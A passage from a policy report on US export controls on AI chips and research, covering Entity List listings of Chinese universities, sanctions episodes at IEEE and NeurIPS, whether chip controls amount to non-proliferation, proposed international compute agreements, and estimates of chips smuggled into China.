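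Dentists who lose access to a microscope because of the controls know at once and can complain. If an oscilloscope ends up in a restricted lab next door, probably nobody outside the university finds out. Officials therefore hear more about purchases the controls wrongly block than about transfers they fail to stop, so it is hard to judge from complaints alone which mistake is more common.

### What researchers can still share

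Even a listed university can take part in much scientific research, because the EAR do not cover published information or fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. For example, a professor in Ohio can write a paper on machine translation with a colleague at a listed university and exchange drafts and results. BIS guidance confirms that the Entity List's licence requirements do not apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research.

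The exclusion depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. A company that pays for a project may check the draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If the company can veto the paper, the exclusion no longer applies. If the researchers choose to keep some results secret, those results can become subject to the EAR.

The controls also exempt teaching in a university's catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories. Most software that anyone can download is exempt too, although the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes an exception for encryption code. A student at a listed university can use PyTorch, the open-source software behind much AI research, but can lose access to commercial software. The American company MathWorks withdrew its engineering program MATLAB from two universities in Harbin in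 June 2020 after BIS listed them.

The research exclusion does not cover physical goods. The Ohio professor can publish with the colleague in China but needs a licence to post a $20 sensor for the same experiment. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that someone gives researchers for their work. If a toolmaker lends a laboratory its unpublished recipe for etching chips, the recipe is still controlled, although the laboratory's published findings are not.

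### Exports that never leave the country

The recipe can require an export licence even if it stays in California. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the recipe needs a licence for China, the laboratory needs one before a Chinese doctoral student may read it. American citizens and permanent residents can read it without one. Using a machine is usually not a deemed export, because a student can train a model on an Nvidia server without learning how to design or make the chips inside.

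Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024) tells the university's researchers that a student's enrolment at a listed university is a red flag. However, BIS does not always treat such students as part of the listed institution, because they don't owe it an employee's duty. The rules are likely to be stricter for a visiting professor on the listed university's payroll, who may count as the university itself and would then need a licence even for ordinary unpublished technology that other Chinese visitors could see without one.

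### The listed universities and institutes

Caltech's January 2024 examples of institutions on the Entity List include Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Tianjin University and the police college in Xinjiang. The list also includes universities in Russia and Syria. Some entries cover shared computing facilities, such as the national supercomputing centre at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The Federal Register (2021) records the addition of four more centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Civilian scientists also use these centres, so restrictions aimed at a military user affect them too.

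BIS explains its listings in the Federal Register, usually in a few sentences. Its entries for three institutions with AI or advanced computing work are as follows:

| Institution | Date listed | Stated grounds | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 5 June 2020 | Seeking American goods for Chinese military programmes, including missiles | All items subject to the EAR; presumption of denial |
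| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 9 May 2024 | Seeking American goods to advance China's quantum technology; involvement in its nuclear programme | All items subject to the EAR; presumption of denial |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 25 March 2025 | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence | The same, plus footnote 4 |

Harbin Institute of Technology has a well-known language processing group. It is also one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with long-standing ties to the Chinese arms industry. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused it specifically of trying to use American technology for missiles. The list exists to address such conduct, so this is the easiest of the three listings to defend. But the entry covers the whole university, including the language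 researchers.

The same 2020 notice added two scientific institutes, the Beijing Computational Science Research Center and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research. BIS listed them with eight other organisations that it described as owned by, run by or directly affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. It accused all ten of buying American goods for harmful activities, but did not say what each had bought. BIS had listed the academy in 1997 and reviewed licence applications for it case by case until the 2020 notice, which introduced a presumption of denial. The newly listed Beijing Computational Science Research Center was subject to the same presumption.

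In 2021, BIS listed the Hefei National Laboratory for Physical Sciences at the Microscale, which is part of USTC, for seeking American goods for military uses (Federal Register, 2021). Two and a half years later, it added the whole university and 21 other organisations for their quantum work (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). BIS did not explain why it had widened the restriction. It may have found that the laboratory was getting goods through the rest of the university, or decided that more of the university's work was a threat.

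Kevin Wolf, who led export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, found the 2024 additions notable because their sole justification was involvement in China's quantum industry. *US Restricts Exports to Top Quantum Labs in China* (Taylor, 2024) quotes him describing them as a declaration that supporting that industry is a national security threat. This is a fair description of most of the group, though BIS also linked USTC to the nuclear programme. If BIS regards the whole field as dangerous, the controls are meant to cover even physicists with no military contracts.

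BAAI is a non-profit institute that publishes many of its models for anyone to use. BIS did not name the models or chips it had in mind when it listed BAAI, or explain what "for defense purposes" meant. A contract with the army would be strong grounds for listing, much stronger than the army's use of a model that BAAI had published for everyone. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reports that BAAI criticised the decision and asked BIS to reverse it, calling AI a shared resource for humanity, like electricity. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without more evidence.

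BAAI faces stricter terms than the two universities because of footnote 4. The universities, like Megaspeed, can normally buy an RTX 4090 D gaming card from Taiwan without a licence, but BAAI cannot.

Being on the Entity List makes less difference for the most powerful AI chips, because under the country-wide control even a cancer researcher at an unlisted Chinese university needs a licence to import an H100.

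### Journals and conferences that went further than the law

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US professional society, publishes many of the world's leading engineering journals. In May 2019, soon after BIS listed Huawei, the IEEE told editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers for its journals, though they could still submit their own. Chinese academics protested, and Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Manuscripts under review are normally intended for publication, so sending one to a Huawei engineer does not usually need a licence.

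In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, made a similar mistake. The organisers ruled out services such as peer review and publishing for sanctioned organisations in a new handbook, which The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) dates to 23 March. The handbook linked to a government search tool whose database, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, included organisations on the Entity List and on another list of companies with alleged military ties. The policy would have affected researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present papers at NeurIPS.

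Chinese scientific societies responded within days. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The federation threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, which matters to Chinese academics' careers. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference. It also stopped counting NeurIPS papers as research results in its funding programmes, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026).

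NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day and apologised, as Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Its corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and their affiliates. NeurIPS considers peer review a service that those sanctions forbid. The corrected page still mistakenly describes the Treasury's sanctions office as part of the State Department.

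In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba.

The IEEE and NeurIPS had reason to be cautious, because an organisation can face a large penalty for breaking sanctions law but no fine for wrongly refusing a reviewer. The protests gave them a reason to avoid excessive caution, and both withdrew their rules within about a week. Smaller institutions may attract less attention when they make the same mistake, so it probably happens more often than the known cases suggest.

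### Conditions attached to American research money

Research funders can restrict collaborations that the EAR allow. The Pentagon publishes a separate list of foreign institutions linked to "problematic activity", known as the 1286 list after the section of the law that created it. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks, reports that the list has grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves any of them. American universities with Pentagon grants also can't use equipment from these institutions.

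In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research at American universities, was also replacing case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted organisations and their employees. In October the Pentagon announced that the American universities it had reviewed had dealt with all their identified relationships with institutions on the 1286 list. China's commerce ministry called such measures discriminatory, according to People's Daily Online's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

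The Ohio professor's joint paper may therefore comply with export law and still cost the university a grant. The difference between the two rules matters little to a researcher who depends on federal money.

### Evidence on collaboration after the listings

Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, studied the Seven Sons by tracking who co-wrote 361,573 papers in the Web of Science database. The universities' joint work with American institutions grew from 2007 until 2019 and then fell, whether the Chinese or the American side led the paper. Their work with other Chinese institutions and with other countries kept growing.

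The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline to the listings. Lu and Xiao date the listing of the two Harbin universities to May 2019, but BIS listed them in June 2020, after the decline had begun. By then the pandemic was disrupting travel, and a presidential proclamation a week earlier had barred many graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military-civil fusion strategy. The study also has no comparison group of similar unlisted universities. Lu and Xiao acknowledge that they have not quantified any causal effect.

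The decline in research collaboration extended well beyond the listed universities. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), a study of 2016 to 2021, found that China's international collaborations dropped sharply in 2021, most of all with the United States. It suggests that this was mainly because fewer Chinese nationals and Chinese-American scholars were working with colleagues in China. It also found fewer authors with posts in both China and the United States.

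Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, examined China's publications by field. The share with a foreign co-author fell everywhere between 2018 and 2025. But Wagner's totals imply that the number of such papers rose:

2018: 604,000 − 464,000 = 140,000 papers, or 23 per cent of the total

2025: 1,310,000 − 1,080,000 = 230,000 papers, or 18 per cent of the total

The share fell because Chinese scientists were publishing far more papers without foreign partners. It fell 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, physics and engineering, but 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and dentistry. This suggests that security rules were not the main cause.

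Wagner's explanation is that scientists keep their most valuable partnerships and let weaker ones lapse. This is plausible, but the study combines all foreign partners, so it would not show a shift from American to European co-authors. Lu and Xiao found that kind of shift at the Seven Sons. Wagner does not claim to measure the effect of any policy.

The paper also compares the language of about 9,000 computer science papers that authors in China published before and after 2018. Security-related words became less common in these papers but more common in the field worldwide. Wagner suggests that researchers were describing similar work in safer terms. Another possibility is that they stopped publishing the most sensitive work internationally.

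The best evidence of harm from listings concerns companies. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank study by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, compared the patents of Chinese companies before and after American restrictions with those of companies the restrictions did not target. The targeted companies produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Companies that began with many patents suffered less. In the restricted fields, American companies with Chinese collaborators also produced fewer patents.

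Universities may respond differently from companies, since the law protects open research and academics care more about papers than patents. A good test would compare each listed university with a similar unlisted one, field by field, for several years before and after the listing. There is even less evidence on student movements and access to computing. *Changes in co-publication patterns* notes that American universities were reporting fewer Chinese students as early as 2019, before BIS added many of the listed universities. This suggests that other causes were already contributing to the decline.

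### The case for listing whole universities

The main argument for broad listings is that Chinese universities have close ties to the armed forces. Kharon describes such ties at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Pentagon added to the 1286 list in 2026 along with Fudan and Shandong universities. A laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school has worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licences that recognise military-quality research and products. The university and the laboratory also had joint institutes and research ties with American universities and companies. Customers pay Kharon to find such connections, but the details are specific enough to take seriously.

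American officials also can't easily tell which department is using a piece of equipment. They need China's consent to visit, as they do for chip factories, and a laboratory can hide an instrument more easily than a factory can hide a production line. The case for treating a university as one buyer gets stronger as staff and equipment move more freely between its departments.

But a broad listing restricts purchases more than it restricts the spread of knowledge. The university's dentists cannot buy a microscope, while its missile engineers can still read American papers and, unless a funder objects, write new ones with American colleagues. The listing also gives the whole university a reason to look for Japanese, European or Chinese suppliers, and American officials may then know less about what its laboratories buy.

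### Narrower ways to draw the line

BIS already restricts parts of some universities. In January 2024 its Unverified List included one engineering department at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and one laboratory at Hunan University. BIS could put a university's weapons laboratories on the Entity List and the rest of the campus on the Unverified List. The university's dentists would then have to sign a form and accept possible checks, but they could still buy a microscope. A dishonest purchasing office could still lie on the form, but if an official caught it, BIS would have a reason to act against the whole university.

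Research licences would be another option. The committee that decides listings can choose case-by-case review, as it did for the weapons academy until 2020, and could apply it to named civilian projects. An exporter would describe the project, its staff and its publication plans, and would lose the licence if the equipment moved. BIS would need enough staff to read the applications, and suppliers would need enough profit to justify the legal work, which is unlikely for a sale as small as one microscope.

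Supervised cloud access suits AI research better, because the chips never reach the university. A data centre abroad could verify each research group, limit its computing power, keep records and close its account if something looked wrong. Operators would still struggle to recognise a disguised military project, and a group could copy a finished model and take it home. The amounts of computing involved can be small, however. A group renting 64 H100s would use:

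64 × 15,832 ≈ 1.01 million TPP

That is about 8 per cent of the 12 million TPP limit that BIS set in November 2026 for data centres serving Chinese companies. The limit probably covers Chinese universities too, since BIS uses "entity" for both universities and companies. The exclusion for recommendation systems would not help most researchers. If BIS requires operators to add up all their Chinese customers, twelve such groups in one data centre would exceed the limit, even if they came from unrelated universities. An operator with a large Chinese commercial customer might be unable to host even one.

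## Are chip controls a form of non-proliferation?

Researchers who favour chip controls often describe them in the language of nuclear policy. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the October 2022 rules the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most powerful AI chips. If that is right, a Chinese cancer researcher who cannot import an H100 is bearing part of the burden of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading. If the controls have another purpose, denying the researcher the chip needs a different justification.

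### Four reasons to refuse a sale

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders, including friendly ones. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, although it was helping to defend both. Governments also refuse exports to weaken a rival's armed forces, to keep a technological or commercial lead, or to punish bad conduct. These purposes differ in whom a government refuses and what would change its mind:

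| Purpose | Whom the government refuses | What could change its mind | Closest American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Anyone who does not yet have the capability | Reliable assurance that the buyer will not acquire it | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
| Military denial | A rival's armed forces and their likely suppliers | An end to the rivalry | October 2022 rule |
| Keeping a lead | Competitors, including civilian ones | Evidence that selling would extend the lead | H200 policy, January 2026 |
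| Punishing conduct | The offender | Better behaviour | Sandvine's listing, 2024 |

The October 2022 rule mentioned nuclear weapons, but China has had them since 1964, so slowing its warhead calculations holds back an existing arsenal, which is military denial rather than non-proliferation. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS has mostly repealed, fits non-proliferation best because it limited exports even to countries that are not US rivals, such as Switzerland, and covered some model weights as well as chips.

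Export controls can apply worldwide without being a form of non-proliferation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into chips, argues that the US government is mainly concerned about particular uses by organisations in China and a handful of other countries, and restricts sales elsewhere because it fears the chips will be diverted to them. The new licence requirement for Brazil fits this account, because BIS did not object to Brazilians developing powerful AI.

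Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". She also criticised a reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. Companies defend such deals by arguing that China would otherwise make the sale, but Toner rejected this argument because China could not make the chips. The deal looks attractive if the goal is a commercial lead, but if the goal is non-proliferation, it looks bad unless the Emirates accept limits on what they do with the chips.

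### The argument in five steps

The case for chip controls as non-proliferation has five premises:

1. Developing the most capable AI takes very many specialised chips.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips.
3. Governments can count the chips and trace where they go.
4. A country that cannot get them will develop dangerous capabilities later.
5. Governments can use the extra time to reduce the danger.

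Belfield offers evidence for the first three. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. A registry of the most powerful chips could therefore start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs are easier to detect than work on algorithms, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity.

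On the fourth premise, Belfield argues that buyers cannot usefully stockpile chips. Highly enriched uranium from the 1960s would still work in a bomb, but a company that hoarded H100s in 2022 now competes against rivals with B300s, which have more than three times the TPP.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) develops the fifth. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The paper argues that governments may one day want to stop the development of dangerous models, and that they can do so only if they can still find most of the world's AI chips. It recommends letting chipmaking tools spread only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Some American strategists would instead use the time to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, while the great powers deter each other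 from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

### Nuclear controls, CoCom and Wassenaar

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent this, and negotiations in Geneva led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons. The others promise not to acquire any, and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. Four of McNamara's eight (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never built a bomb, though American security guarantees were part of the reason.

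India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions of sale.

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) for a different purpose, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser group whose members agree on a list of sensitive goods but make their own licensing decisions.

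| Regime | Participants | Inspection | What restricted countries receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, in force since 1970 | About 190 states, including China | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on civilian material | Peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since the mid-1970s | 48 states, including China | Most buyers must accept IAEA checks | Fuel and equipment, if they comply |
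| CoCom, 1949–1994 | The United States and 16 allies at its largest | No inspectorate | Occasional exceptions |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states, including Russia but not China | None | Nothing specific |
| US chip controls, since 2022 | The United States, with narrower Dutch and Japanese controls | American officials, if the host government consents | Case-by-case licences for some chips |

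The chip controls look much more like CoCom than like the NPT. Their main target is China, a rival that already develops advanced AI and has made no promise in exchange for access. CoCom also limited computers by a calculated processing speed, and it had to raise the limits as ordinary machines got faster. The 4,800 TPP limit similarly came to cover a gaming card. But CoCom's members had to agree on what to restrict, whereas the United States can use the foreign direct product rule on companies whose governments disagree. Wassenaar would be a poor place to seek agreement on chip controls, because Russia can block changes to the list and Taiwan is not a member.

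The goods differ too. The IAEA cannot rule out a bomb once about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form is missing. Inspectors can look for amounts that small because few sites handle the material. By contrast, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nuclear material also has a physical dividing line, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to under 5 per cent and bombs typically need about 90. This line helps explain why the United States can have nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and accept limits on enriching it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent to this sharp distinction. The same H100 can screen new drugs or train a cyber-attack model without any physical change.

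### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

The first and fourth premises get weaker as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year at first and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

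These figures are prices for running models, so they do not show how many chips a developer needs for training. Some of the early price drop may also come from companies ending a premium they charged while a capability was new. For training, Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s for three months. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies before the access limit applies. To fit, the training run would have to shrink by a factor of:

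10,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 13.2

At 3-fold a year, that takes about two years and four months. At 60-fold it takes less than eight months.

Supporters of controls can reply that the leading companies benefit from the same improvements, so they will reach each new capability first. This is a good argument for controls as a way to keep a lead, but a weaker one for controls as non-proliferation, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after the leaders have built a better one.

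Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests using "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. Governments and companies could use that time to patch software or improve defences against disease. Toner considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. Barnett instead proposes restricting research that reduces the computing needed for a given capability, at least once governments have decided to halt development. That would go far beyond the current controls, which exempt published research.

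### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls cannot undo the release of a model's weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap on private tests is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

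Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, so AI capabilities are spreading from the country that the controls mainly target. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which one of these models, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep using it whatever happens to the supply of chips.

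The usual reply is that downloading a model is easier than running it. A study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found that the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more AI processors. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower.

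But even a very large model needs few chips by the standards of a data centre. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 takes:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, or 20 H100s

That would put it out of reach for most individuals, but not for a government, a sizeable company or a well-funded criminal group. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model a restricted country runs at once, which matters if AI agents do much of its research or hacking. They cannot stop others from acquiring the capability, so open weights are the most serious objection to treating the controls as non-proliferation.

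### Counting chips that have ordinary uses

The third premise is stronger for chips still at the factory than for chips already sold. Ansari points out that export controls do not themselves provide a way to check who uses a chip after delivery. This gap exists regardless of how many chips have evaded the controls.

Software can help detect AI training inside a data centre. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Researchers got that result in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

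Belfield responds to the objection that chips have too many ordinary uses by noting that the most powerful AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of chips made with processes finer than 7 nm, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A control on those chips leaves nearly all of the industry unaffected. This is a fair defence of the 3A090 thresholds, but it does not cover the foundry rule or the tool controls, which also affect phone processors and washing-machine chips.

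Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists what nuclear non-proliferation has required, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It describes that effort as at least somewhat enforceable because bomb-makers need enriched uranium. Limiting access to chips can work the same way only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

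### The incentive to build a rival supply chain

Denying a buyer a technology gives it a reason to make its own, which over time undermines the second premise. Pakistan built its uranium enrichment plant with designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European suppliers. Belfield accepts that a chip regime would encourage domestic production, but argues that existing controls already do so and that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away.

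The NPT weakens this incentive by giving states without weapons a legitimate way to get reactors and fuel. American chip policy has no real equivalent. The H200 licences, for example, do not offer China more chips in return for inspections or limits on its AI development.

### Replacing unilateral controls with an agreement

Belfield would add such a bargain through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which member states would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied with safety rules drawn up by a new International AI Agency. The model is Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield expects complaints that the scheme is hierarchical and hostile to China, and replies that it at least gives excluded countries a way in. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China,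 in which case China would stay excluded.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations), monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that moves towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The coalition would keep export controls and use them against countries that stayed out, so China would help to enforce controls that now target it.

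The arithmetic shows how much stricter this is than current American policy. An H100 running 8-bit calculations at half its peak speed does about 990 trillion a second:

16 H100s: 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 trillion) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

757 H100s: 10²⁴ ÷ (757 × 990 trillion) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days

A Chinese company renting just under BIS's limit could complete a banned training run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI and some useful technology, and that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote. A government that wants controls mainly to stay ahead in AI would have little reason to sign.

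*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also calls for international rules that could halt large training runs. Its plan would combine export controls with a global chip registry, production quotas and chips that stop working after a set amount of computation.

Any such agreement depends on checking that the other side is complying. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras, if governments let them in. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove its location by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. Ansari finds that the devices a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters that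 count a chip's calculations, are the least developed. They could take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to become common.

Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. Missiles are easier to count than chips, but the treaties show that rivals can agree to inspections when they fear an unrestrained race more.

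Unilateral controls could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. That advantage would shrink if the controls led China to build a separate supply chain, because inspectors would then have to count chips at factories that no outside supplier could monitor.

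## How many restricted chips have reached Chinese firms

Any agreement to inspect AI chips would need a count of the chips China already has. Most public counts come from private researchers, who work from court filings, customs data, company accounts and interviews. Chinese companies get restricted computing power by smuggling chips, using overseas subsidiaries, renting chips abroad and buying them under licence. Licensed sales are legal, so they don't count as leakage. Most rentals were also legal until November 2026.

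Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.5. An H20 counts as only 0.15, although it runs models well.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

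The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They first added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one American indictment of people linked to the server maker Super Micro. Another two-fifths comes from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now on the Entity List. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, so the model allows for anything from none to all of them reaching China.

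The researchers then scaled up the total to include smuggling that nobody had noticed. They assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it, most likely about 25 per cent, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived:

80 per cent detected: 150,000 ÷ 0.80 = 187,500

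25 per cent detected: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

10 per cent detected: 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000

The answer depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody has measured for chips.

The second method is based on the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and reporters can talk to the sellers. It multiplies the probable number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), which gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first method. The two results are reasonably close but not fully independent, because some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence.

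Other estimates rely on some of the same work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's market method. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds its own 2025 estimate to the CNAS figure, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000.

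Customs data provide separate evidence on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. But countries often record goods in transit differently, and not every server contains a restricted chip.

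The Information, a technology news site, made a much larger claim about one network, alleging that companies connected to Megaspeed helped move at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* breaks the sum down into $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed, $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, and the rest through a Shanghai company. But $4.6 billion is also the reported value of everything Megaspeed imported, including the chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, so the total is probably too high unless Megaspeed later moved those chips to China too.

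Documented cases involve far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese procurement records showing that universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so these are minimum figures.

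Nvidia long denied that its best chips were reaching China. On 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath in a closed House session that some had been diverted, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. His account is reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, Huang told a public Senate hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

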